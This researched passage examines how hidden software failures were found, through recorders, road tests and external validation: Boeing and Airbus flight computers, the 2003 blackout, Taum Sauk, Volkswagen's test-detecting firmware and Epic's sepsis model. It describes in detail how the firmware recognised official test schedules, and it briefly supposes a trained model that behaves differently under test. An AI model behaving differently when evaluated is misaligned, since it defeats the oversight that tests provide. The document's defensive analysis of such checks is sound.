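Even that estimate was probably too low. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 4,000 aircraft that each flew for 30 years (round numbers chosen for illustration), there would be one crash per 8,000 aircraft-years. Roughly 350 aircraft were flying during the 132 days between the two crashes, or about 130 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash in that period would have been about 1 in 60. The second crash may have been very bad luck, but it is more likely that the analysts relied too much on the pilots' responses. Leveson's complaint about calculated risks applies here, although the analysts' calculation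 was alarming and the FAA still accepted the risk.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report and severely criticized Boeing and the FAA. The sequence of events is better supported, because it comes from the two countries' accident investigators, who also found fault with others. For instance, the Lion Air mechanic had supplied photographs as proof of the sensor repair, but investigators determined that they showed a different aircraft. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union, Canada and others had acted.

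### The A320 and a software version

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped by itself. The autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds, and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa, Florida.

JetBlue's technical staff used flight recorder data to identify the faulty part, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. It was one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported the finding on 5 November, six days after the event. JetBlue replaced the computer, tested the system, found no further faults and returned the aircraft to service.

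A new computer would not have protected other aircraft with the same weakness. On 28 November, 29 days after the event, Airbus told operators that one hardware type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, according to Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have the problem, so airlines had to reinstall the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. The work took about three hours.

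European and US regulators made the instruction compulsory on the same day. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, according to the Belgian solar research centre SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, and fewer than 100 were still waiting for the change on 1 December. In the United States, about 550 of 2,007 registered aircraft were affected, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). Some of the software that airlines removed was an update designed to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

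Airbus and the regulators acted without proof of what had happened inside the computer. A flight data recorder does not store a computer's working memory, so it can show that the elevators moved wrongly but not that a bit flipped. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a bit flip caused by radiation.

The source of the radiation is also uncertain. Airbus (2025) said publicly that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. But no burst of solar particles was under way on 30 October, the day of the incident, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray from beyond the solar system more likely. A powerful solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its usual level on 11 November, twelve days after the incident.

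New software could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation because much of the protection is itself software. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes his work on the landing gear of the Airbus A380. The programmers kept three copies of every critical value so that the program could both detect and repair a corrupted copy. Daniels offers the guess that L104 introduced a function without such copies and without a cross-check by the other computer.

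In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) suggested that the new version might contain a decision that depended on a value sensitive to corruption, or that the computers running L104 might have different hardware. Airbus's instructions make a hardware difference unlikely, because on aircraft that allowed it, mechanics loaded the older software onto the same computers. Responsibility for the code is less clear. Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that the function in question ran on software outside its responsibility, according to another post in the same thread.

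Passengers who sued JetBlue and Airbus dispute the radiation account. Their complaint, described in AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, alleges that JetBlue knew the autopilot had a recurring glitch when control switched from one ELAC to the other. They point out that French experts mentioned such a switch but not radiation. The French note, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says that the drop probably happened during a switchover, but it relies on what US authorities reported to France, so it is not a separate finding. The two accounts are also compatible, since a corrupted value could have caused the fault that made control switch over.

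The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which leads the investigation, published its preliminary report on 29 January 2026. In its latest text, which the independent site NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, the NTSB lists a concern with the software's design as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the European regulator's July 2026 update to its order, still called a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor".

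Designers can have software record bit flips. The A380 landing gear software counted the corruptions it repaired and stored the count in memory that survives a power cut. If every flight computer kept such a count, engineers could learn how often radiation corrupts data in service. Neither side in the argument over Toyota's throttle had such a figure. Daniels would like to see the counts from aircraft and suspects that bit flips are quite common at cruising altitude.

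An earlier Airbus case took much longer to resolve despite good recordings. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean and injured more than 100 people. One of its three air data units had sent false spikes in the angle of attack, and two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got past a filter in the flight control software. Australian investigators published their final report in December 2011. They found the design limitation in the software and judged a bit flip extremely unlikely.

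### Five seconds before a crash

A car's event data recorder is usually part of the computer that fires the airbags. It keeps overwriting a short stretch of data and saves the latest stretch when it detects a crash. Manufacturers first used these recorders mainly to study how airbags performed, so many early models, including the one in Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry, stored the force of the impact and little else. Later Toyota recorders also saved about five seconds of data from before the impact, sampling the car's speed, engine speed, accelerator and brake switch once a second.

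These four readings can separate explanations that are hard to tell apart from complaints. If the driver pressed the wrong pedal, the recorder should show the accelerator pressed and the brake off. If the accelerator pedal was trapped, the recorder should show it pressed and, once the driver reacted, the brake on as well. If software opened the throttle, the recorder should show the engine speeding up with the accelerator released.

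In 2010, Toyota gave NHTSA the equipment to read the recorders in its cars. That August, the agency briefed Congress on 58 cars whose drivers had alleged unintended acceleration. The recorders showed no braking in 35 of the cars and partial braking in 14. The other nine cases varied and included one trapped pedal. NHTSA read the results as strong evidence of pedal error. That is the natural reading for the 35 cars, since most of their drivers presumably believed they were braking.

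One objection is that a software failure might corrupt the recorder's evidence as well as the throttle, because the recorder got its pedal data from the car's other computers. If Task X had stopped running in a Camry, for example, the accelerator reading might be stale. This is a fair reason not to treat the recorder's data as independent evidence. But hiding the brake signal would take a further failure, and it is hard to believe that this happened in 35 cars.

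A recorder that takes one reading a second can also miss a brief press of the brake, and an on/off brake switch cannot show how hard the driver pressed. A five-second recording may cover only the end of a long runaway, after the driver has braked without success and given up.

The recorder readings are good evidence about the common causes of these events but weak evidence about rare ones, mainly because they cover only 58 cars. If software causes a share *p* of such events, the chance of seeing no software case among 58 randomly chosen cars is (1 − *p*)⁵⁸, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 5 percent. So even if pedals and mats explained all 58 cars, software could still have caused one event in twenty, or about 150 of the 3,054 complaints about Toyotas. The sample was also not random, because a recorder saves data only after an impact, and a driver who stops the car safely leaves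 no record.

If a car has a crash recorder, US rules require it to capture a minimum set of data, including speed, accelerator or throttle position, and brake use every half second for the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that extends this to 20 seconds with ten samples a second. Longer recordings will show more of what the driver did, but the rules do not require any data about which software tasks were running. Cars that drive themselves also need to record those tasks, or at least whether the driver or the software was in control.

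### The alarm program that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people. The utility at the centre of it, FirstEnergy, ran its grid from a control room in Akron, where software was supposed to sound an alarm when a line or generator failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada*, reconstructed the afternoon:

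- At 14:14, the alarm program stopped producing alarms. Nothing told the operators.
- At 14:27, a high-voltage line that FirstEnergy shared with a neighbouring utility switched off and on again. The neighbour telephoned a few minutes later, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm.
- At 14:41, the server running the alarm program failed. Its software moved automatically to a backup server, and the stalled alarm program moved with it. The backup failed at 14:54.
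- Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and switched off, again without an alarm.
- At 15:08, computer staff finished restarting the main server. They believed they had fixed the problem and did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked.
- At 15:42, an operator told the computer staff that something was seriously wrong with the system.
- At 16:06, another major line switched off and the failure began to cascade. It had run its course by about 16:13.

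For 88 minutes, FirstEnergy's control room had no working alarm system, but it looked the same as on a quiet afternoon. The operators trusted the absence of alarms over what people told them by telephone. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages when the servers failed, but the pages covered only the servers, and no routine test checked whether the alarm program still worked. A simple test would send a dummy alarm every few minutes to an independent device that checks that it arrives, as a watchdog for the program's output.

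The backup server did not help because it took over the program in its stalled state. A second copy of a neural network would likewise have the same faults as the first.

*Tracking the Blackout Bug* (Poulsen, 2004) reports that General Electric, which had supplied the software, took about eight weeks to find the fault. The code ran to millions of lines, and the failure had left no record of its cause. Engineers reproduced the failure by slowing the system down, adding delays and feeding in alarms. They found a race condition in which two processes could write to the same data structure at the same time, within a window of milliseconds. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The software had run for more than three million hours at various sites without anyone encountering this fault.

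Besides the alarm fault, the task force blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, its failure to trim trees, and weak support from the regional coordinator that should have been watching over it. The coordinator's own monitoring also lapsed that day because an analyst, while correcting a problem, switched off the automatic runs of a program that checks the state of the grid and forgot to switch them back on.

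FirstEnergy's alarm software also handled its logging, so the fault that stopped the alarms also left gaps in the log. Investigators relied on recordings from other equipment across the region. Many of the clocks disagreed, so putting the events in order took a great deal of work, and the task force recommended recorders with synchronised time.

A broken recorder can go unnoticed for much longer than 88 minutes, because nobody needs it until an accident. After a medical Learjet crashed in Philadelphia in 2025 and killed eight people, investigators found that its cockpit voice recorder had probably been broken for years. The aircraft also had no flight data recorder, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Docket on the Philadelphia Medevac Crash*, so no recorder captured the flight.

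### A reservoir with the wrong water level

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri stores energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir at night and letting it run down through turbines during the day. Before dawn on 14 December 2005, the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. Water poured over the wall and washed out the embankment. About five million cubic metres ran down the mountain in less than half an hour and swept away the home of a state park superintendent, his wife and their three children, who all survived.

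Staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission explained the failure in their *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach of the Upper Dam* (2006). The control system calculated the water level from pressure sensors inside pipes on the reservoir's sloping lining. The pipes' fastenings had come loose and the pipes had bent upwards, raising the sensors. With less water above them, the sensors measured less pressure, so the system calculated a level several feet too low. The pumps were set to stop at a reading of 1,594 feet above sea level, but the water passed the lowest part of the wall, at about 1,597 feet, before the reading reached that limit.

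The owner, AmerenUE, had installed a separate safeguard, two probes that would stop the pumps when water touched them. But the wall had settled unevenly over the years, and AmerenUE had placed the probes higher than its lowest part, so water ran over there before it could reach them. The control logic also required both probes to be wet. This prevents needless shutdowns when one probe gives a false signal, though it also means that a single dead probe disables the protection.

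Unlike the FirstEnergy alarm, this monitoring system never stopped, but the water level it logged was wrong. The readings were steady and plausible, so anyone who read the log that night would have thought the reservoir still had room for more water. An engineer could have used the pumps' running time and power use to estimate roughly how much water they had moved, and comparing that estimate with the logged level might have exposed the error.

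Workers had already seen water go over the wall on 25 September, and partly blamed the wind. Staff then found that the sensor pipes had moved. They lowered the pumps' shut-off point by two feet and postponed the repair. The sensor error later grew beyond that margin, and the reservoir failed 80 days after the first overflow.

### How long each cause took to find

Where a recording covered the part that failed, investigators found the faulty function or computer in about a week. Without one, they needed weeks of experiments or never found the fault. The Tyler physicist was quick because the operator's memory of her keystrokes served as the log. Airliner accidents also bring in an agency with legal powers, expert staff and the manufacturer's cooperation, so the comparison is not a fair test of recordings alone. But the A320 and Learjet cases show that the recording matters even with the same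 agency in charge.

How quickly investigators diagnose a fault also does not reliably predict how much harm follows. They understood MCAS sooner than almost any other fault here, but a second aircraft still crashed. Airbus knew less about its computer in November 2025 than Boeing knew about MCAS in November 2018, but it could remove the suspect software in three hours per aircraft, and the regulators did not wait for proof.

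| Case | What the recordings contained | Time to find the cause | What happened before the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler, 1986 | No internal record; the operator remembered her keystrokes | About three weeks from the first Tyler accident, ten months from the first overdose anywhere | A second Tyler patient received a fatal overdose |
| Blackout, 2003 | Nothing from the alarm program; timed events from other equipment | 88 minutes to recognise that something was wrong, about eight weeks to find the race condition | About 50 million people lost power |
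| Taum Sauk, 2005 | A plausible but false water level | Staff found the loose pipes within weeks of the September overflow | The reservoir failed 80 days after that overflow |
| Toyota Camry, Bookout crash, 2007 | Nothing from before the crash | Still disputed; a jury decided after six years | Lawsuits continued for years |
| Qantas A330, 2008 | False spikes in the angle of attack | More than three years to the final report | Airbus redesigned the software that processes the angle |
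| 737 MAX, Lion Air, 2018 | Both sensors, the automatic commands and the pilots' responses | Nine days to the FAA's order | A second crash after 132 days; the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later |
| JetBlue A320, 2025 | The aircraft's movements and a computer fault, but not the computer's memory | Six days to the computer, 29 to the software version; the trigger remained unconfirmed in July 2026 | Airlines flew with the suspect version for 29 days |

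## Independent measurement in real use: diesel emissions and a hospital sepsis model

Recorders help investigators after an accident, but some hidden failures never cause an event that anyone would investigate. A diesel car that emits too much pollution drives normally, and when hospital software misses an infection, the result looks like an ordinary late diagnosis. University researchers exposed one failure of each kind by measuring what the hidden component did in everyday use and comparing that with its maker's results.

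### Three diesel cars in California

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog, and the engine's control unit can limit them in several ways. It can send some exhaust back into the engine, but this produces more soot and puts more load on the particulate filter. It can store the gases in a catalyst called a lean NOx trap, but the engine then has to burn extra fuel every few minutes to clean the trap. It can also inject urea into the exhaust, but somebody has to refill the urea tank. These drawbacks give manufacturers a motive to use these methods less when nobody is measuring emissions.

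European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted an average of four to seven times the legal limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted similar measurements in the United States and turned to a team at West Virginia University. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

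*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports road tests of three diesel cars certified to meet US emissions limits. Two had the same 2.0-litre engine, one with a lean NOx trap and the other with urea injection. The third had a 3.0-litre engine and urea injection. A scan of the cars' computers found no fault codes. The team then fitted each car with a portable analyser that sampled the exhaust as they drove. The five routes covered a highway near Los Angeles, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The team also drove the 2.0-litre car with urea injection about 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle.

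The car with the trap emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides on the five routes. The smaller urea car emitted 5 to 20 times the limit and averaged six times the limit on the long trip. The 3.0-litre car stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, also tested the two worst cars in its laboratory, and both passed easily. The trap car emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre there, about half the limit of 0.043. On the road it emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as in the laboratory. The starting conditions would normally make the laboratory figure higher, because the laboratory test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually highest, and the road tests began with a warm engine.

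Hills, traffic and the weight of the equipment could explain part of the excess. But the third car carried more equipment than the other two and still met the limit on four of the five routes, so road testing alone does not explain readings 15 times too high. Thompson and colleagues called the cars A, B and C, accused no one, and warned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about a whole class of vehicle. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst as Volkswagens.

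### From the report to the violation notice

The report came out in May 2014. It first alerted the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), by the agency's Office of Inspector General. CARB then did much of the follow-up. CAFEE, the West Virginia research centre, said in a later presentation (2019) that CARB had "carried the torch" and that "serendipity played a major role".

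On 18 September 2015, 16 months after the report, the EPA issued a notice of violation alleging that four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that recognised official emissions tests. The notice covered about 482,000 cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. In November the EPA added cars with 3.0-litre engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. By January 2017, Volkswagen owed $4.3 billion in US civil and criminal penalties, and prosecutors had indicted six of its executives and employees.

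### How the engine computer recognised a test

In a standard test, a driver follows a published schedule of speeds while the car's wheels turn on rollers. The main US city test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. Anyone can look up how far a car should have travelled at each moment, and Volkswagen's software used that information. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out the details from the firmware, the software stored in the engine's control unit:

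1. When the engine started, the software switched to test mode if the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil and the air pressure were within set limits. Almost any ordinary start satisfied these conditions.
2. It then tracked the time since the car had begun to move and the distance covered. For each known test, it stored an upper and a lower limit on the distance at each moment.
3. If the distance went outside the limits for one test, the software ruled that test out for the rest of the trip.
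4. Once it had ruled out every test, it switched to road mode and changed the settings for fuel injection, exhaust recirculation and, in some versions, urea.

A driver travelling at a steady 110 km/h covers 18 km in the first ten minutes and would soon be outside all the limits. The US city test averages 34 km/h and the highway test 78 km/h.

Volkswagen's software treated every trip as a test until the evidence ruled that out, because switching to road mode during a real test would have exposed the deception. Misclassifying an ordinary trip as a test would not have harmed Volkswagen, since the car would only have run cleaner for a while.

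Later versions also checked the steering wheel, which drivers don't need to turn when a car is on rollers. In Passat firmware dated December 2014, three of the ten stored profiles stopped matching if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from centre for over a second. These three had much looser distance limits, and one matched ten different official tests. The steering check reduced the risk that they would also match ordinary trips. CARB was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

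Contag and colleagues found a simpler method in the Fiat 500X, based only on how long the engine had been running. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of a standard test, the software cleaned the car's NOx trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. A timer doesn't strictly detect a test, but it has a similar effect.

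The documents for Volkswagen's control unit called the check for emissions testing an "acoustic condition", so a reviewer might have mistaken it for a noise setting. Bosch supplied the unit and wrote the code, and the carmakers set the values that activated it.

### Searching 924 firmware images

Contag and colleagues worked without source code, unlike Michael Barr's team, which had read Toyota's in a guarded room. They bought or downloaded compiled firmware from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify engines. The enthusiasts had also obtained internal Bosch documents. After analyzing one version of the firmware by hand, the researchers wrote a program to look for the same check in others.

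The program searched for the structure of the calculation because names and memory addresses changed between versions. To check a trip against a test, the software has to look up two stored curves for the same moment and compare the distance travelled with both. The program found pairs of such look-ups, extracted the curves and compared them with the official test schedules. If a pair of curves closely follows a US government test for half an hour, it was probably stored to detect that test.

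The researchers ran the program on 963 firmware images, and it completed its analysis of 924. It found the check in 406 of these, or 44 percent, and in 333 of the 406 at least one test profile was active. In 247 images the researchers also confirmed that the check changed the exhaust recirculation settings. The analysis took less than two minutes per image on average. The 44 percent does not estimate the share of Volkswagen cars with the software, because the collection contained many revisions for the same models and was not weighted by sales.

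This search worked because the researchers already knew what to look for. The program would have missed Fiat's timer, and a manufacturer could detect a test from other clues, such as temperature or engine torque. The researchers couldn't fully authenticate the documents they got from enthusiasts, though the key parts matched the firmware. Their analysis confirmed and explained the road test results, but without those tests they would have had little reason to search for a hidden emissions check.

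### Why years of official tests missed it

The EPA Office of Inspector General gives three reasons. Diesel cars were a very small part of the US fleet and did not seem to need special attention. Volkswagen did not disclose the software, although manufacturers must declare any feature that changes how the emission controls work. And the EPA relied on its standard test schedules.

The reliance on standard schedules mattered most, because it made the rest of the programme much weaker than it looked. Manufacturers tested cars before sale, and the EPA repeated some of those tests. From 2004, manufacturers also had to test customers' cars after about 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and the EPA tested some customers' cars itself. But US rules required road tests only for heavy vehicles, not passenger cars. Volkswagen's software could recognise the schedule in each laboratory test, so even many passes would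 have been weak evidence about emissions on the road.

Fox Business reported that outside experts told the auditors there had been no clear red flags. That may be true of Volkswagen's diesels, but the EPA already knew that a car's software could make it run cleaner under test conditions than on the road. In 1995 it had caught General Motors doing this with some Cadillacs. Official tests ran with the air conditioning off, and the software switched to a dirtier fuel mixture when a driver turned the air conditioning on. Volkswagen itself had failed to declare two devices in the 1970s.

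The EPA has since added "special testing," in which it changes the standard schedules, invents new ones and measures some cars on the road. Even a modest change to a schedule can prevent software that compares a trip with a stored curve from recognizing the test. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments measured almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to a University of Michigan article. Most of those manufacturers admitted that their software reduced the emission controls on the road but claimed that legal exemptions allowed it, so the measurements did not settle whether the cars broke the law.

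### A sepsis model inside hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can prevent deaths. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospital staff about the condition. The model ran inside the record software and calculated a weighted sum of data that staff had already entered, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication, with weights learned from past patients. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

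Every 15 minutes, the model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Staff received an alert when the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, and many hospitals install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model on their own hospital's records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared its scores from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 with what then happened to the patients. An external validation is a test by people other than the maker on data from another place or time. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. The following table is based on their published counts.

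| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Several standard measures can be read from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged. It was 843 out of 2,552, or 33 percent, so the model missed two-thirds of the cases.
- Specificity is the share of other stays that it correctly left alone. It was 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83 percent.
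- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right. It was 843 out of 6,971, or 12 percent, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.
- The alert rate was 6,971 out of 38,455, or 18 percent of all stays.

The absence of an alert was also not very reassuring, since 5.4 percent of patients without one developed sepsis, compared with 6.6 percent of all patients.

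All of these numbers depend on the threshold, because a lower one would catch more cases and produce more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, and the Michigan team measured 0.63.

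The model also added little to what doctors were already doing. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to 60 percent of the patients the model missed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment, while the researchers used clinical signs to determine when sepsis began. A model can predict fairly well which patients will get a sepsis billing code without warning anyone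 in time to help them.

The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order partly reflects the doctor's opinion. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarises a study in which Kamran and colleagues tested how much such late information mattered. The model's accuracy fell when they counted only its earlier predictions.

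Other hospitals had similar problems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two county emergency departments in Texas, the model flagged 14.7 percent of sepsis cases and that half of its alerts came after sepsis had begun. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

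Conditions could also change within one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff when many more patients are seriously ill.

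### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Currey and Tarabichi (2025) measured an AUROC of 0.90 for the new version in 35,076 emergency department visits. The largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had retrained the model on local data. Both versions ran on the same patients, and the new one performed better at every site.

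In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version of the sepsis model that Epic supplies without local retraining. They used 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the model ran without showing staff its scores.

| Test | Version | AUROC per stay | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
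| Michigan, 2021 | Original | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Original | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Revised, retrained locally | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Revised, not retrained | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The model has improved, and this time the independent results agree with Epic's own, which were between 0.83 and 0.86. But most alerts are still false, which happens even with a good model because sepsis is uncommon. The four health systems needed very different thresholds to catch 60 percent of cases, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed many more patients with sepsis if it had used Emory's threshold.

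The model also produces no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the site, so the accuracy figures do not cover some of the patients who fall ill fastest.

Tuttle and colleagues showed that the sepsis model's measured performance depends heavily on how researchers evaluate it. The usual method judges the model by each patient's highest score. In their version, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. Nurses could not apply that rule, because nobody knows in advance when sepsis will begin. The researchers then repeated the analysis at each hour of the stay, testing whether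 a high score in the previous two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

That result is probably pessimistic for hospitals that retrain the model. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour window, and found AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85. But only one in every 21 to 35 high scores was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. For a nurse who has to respond to each alert, this rate is more useful than the AUROC for a whole stay.

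### Deliberate and accidental mismatches

Volkswagen's software deliberately made laboratory results unrepresentative of normal driving. Nothing suggests that Epic did anything similar. Its developers tested their sepsis model against an outcome that was easy to extract from records but differed from the one doctors cared about. Both companies' good results were genuine, but they came from conditions that did not match ordinary use.

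Regulators can defeat software like Volkswagen's by changing the test without notice. An unannounced test of Epic's sepsis model against billing codes would have given the same inflated result, because that evaluation needed a better definition of success. A trained model that behaved differently under test would also need unpredictable tests, even if no programmer had written code to detect testing.

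### What an outside tester needs

The cars were much easier for outsiders to test than the sepsis model. The West Virginia team could rent them and measure their exhaust without Volkswagen's permission or code. Outsiders can't test a hospital model this way because patient records are private. The Michigan researchers worked for a hospital system that used the model, so they had both its scores and the records. A contract that forbade publishing the results, or a product that did not store its scores, would have prevented the study.

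A tester also needs something reliable to compare the output with. For nitrogen oxides, the team had a legal limit and an analyser they had checked against laboratory equipment. Sepsis has no equivalent instrument. Wong and colleagues used a standard clinical definition, which counts a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsens around the time staff order a culture and antibiotics. Its results don't always match the judgment of doctors who read the full records, and it misses any patient whose sepsis nobody treated.

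The number of cases needed to detect a failure depends on how large and how common it is. Three cars were enough to raise the alarm about Volkswagen because every car of the same type ran the same software and the excess emissions were very large. If a fault affected one car in a hundred, three randomly chosen cars would include a faulty one only about 3 percent of the time. A road test like this would have been very unlikely to find the kind of rare throttle failure suspected in Toyotas.

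The sepsis model's 33 percent sensitivity was measured on 2,552 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points by the usual formula. A hospital with 50 cases a year would have a margin of about 13 points after one year, so it could not tell whether its model caught a fifth of the cases or nearly half. It would have to combine several years of data, during which the model or the patients might change, or share results with other hospitals.

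### When treatment changes the outcome

A warning about a patient is harder to check than a car's exhaust because the warning is supposed to change what happens to the patient, whereas measuring exhaust does not change it.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If staff respond quickly and prevent 10 of those cases, a later evaluation finds only 20 cases and counts the 10 prevented cases as false alarms. The model therefore looks less accurate when staff prevent more cases.

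An alert can also make its own prediction appear correct. If a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics because of an alert, the patient meets half of the standard definition of sepsis. If the patient's organ function is also worse, perhaps for an unrelated reason, the records will show a case of sepsis that the model predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated their results. They found no noticeable change in the sepsis rate at the four health systems after the new version arrived, and the older version had already been producing alerts there. This is some evidence against a large effect in one direction, but prevented cases and extra diagnoses could partly cancel out.

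Running a model silently, as the Boston hospitals did, removes the influence of the alerts but not that of doctors who treat patients on their own judgement. The four health systems in the larger study could not switch their alerts off for a comparison because they relied on them for patient care. Silent testing also can't show whether alerts help patients. To find out, hospitals would have to compare deaths among similar patients treated with and without the alerts, preferably assigned at random. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to do this.

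## Crash investigations of driving software that uses machine learning

A car that hits a pedestrian brings police, and sometimes federal investigators, whereas a hospital can overlook a missed case of sepsis. If software was driving, investigators may have far more data than the few seconds of speed and pedal use in an ordinary crash recorder. Experimental self-driving cars store their sensor data and the label and predicted path that the software gave each nearby object. But the company that built the car holds this recording, and outsiders usually need the company's help to read it.

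### Tempe, 2018: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. Uber gave the NTSB data from the whole trip and played back the sensor output, which investigators used to build the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

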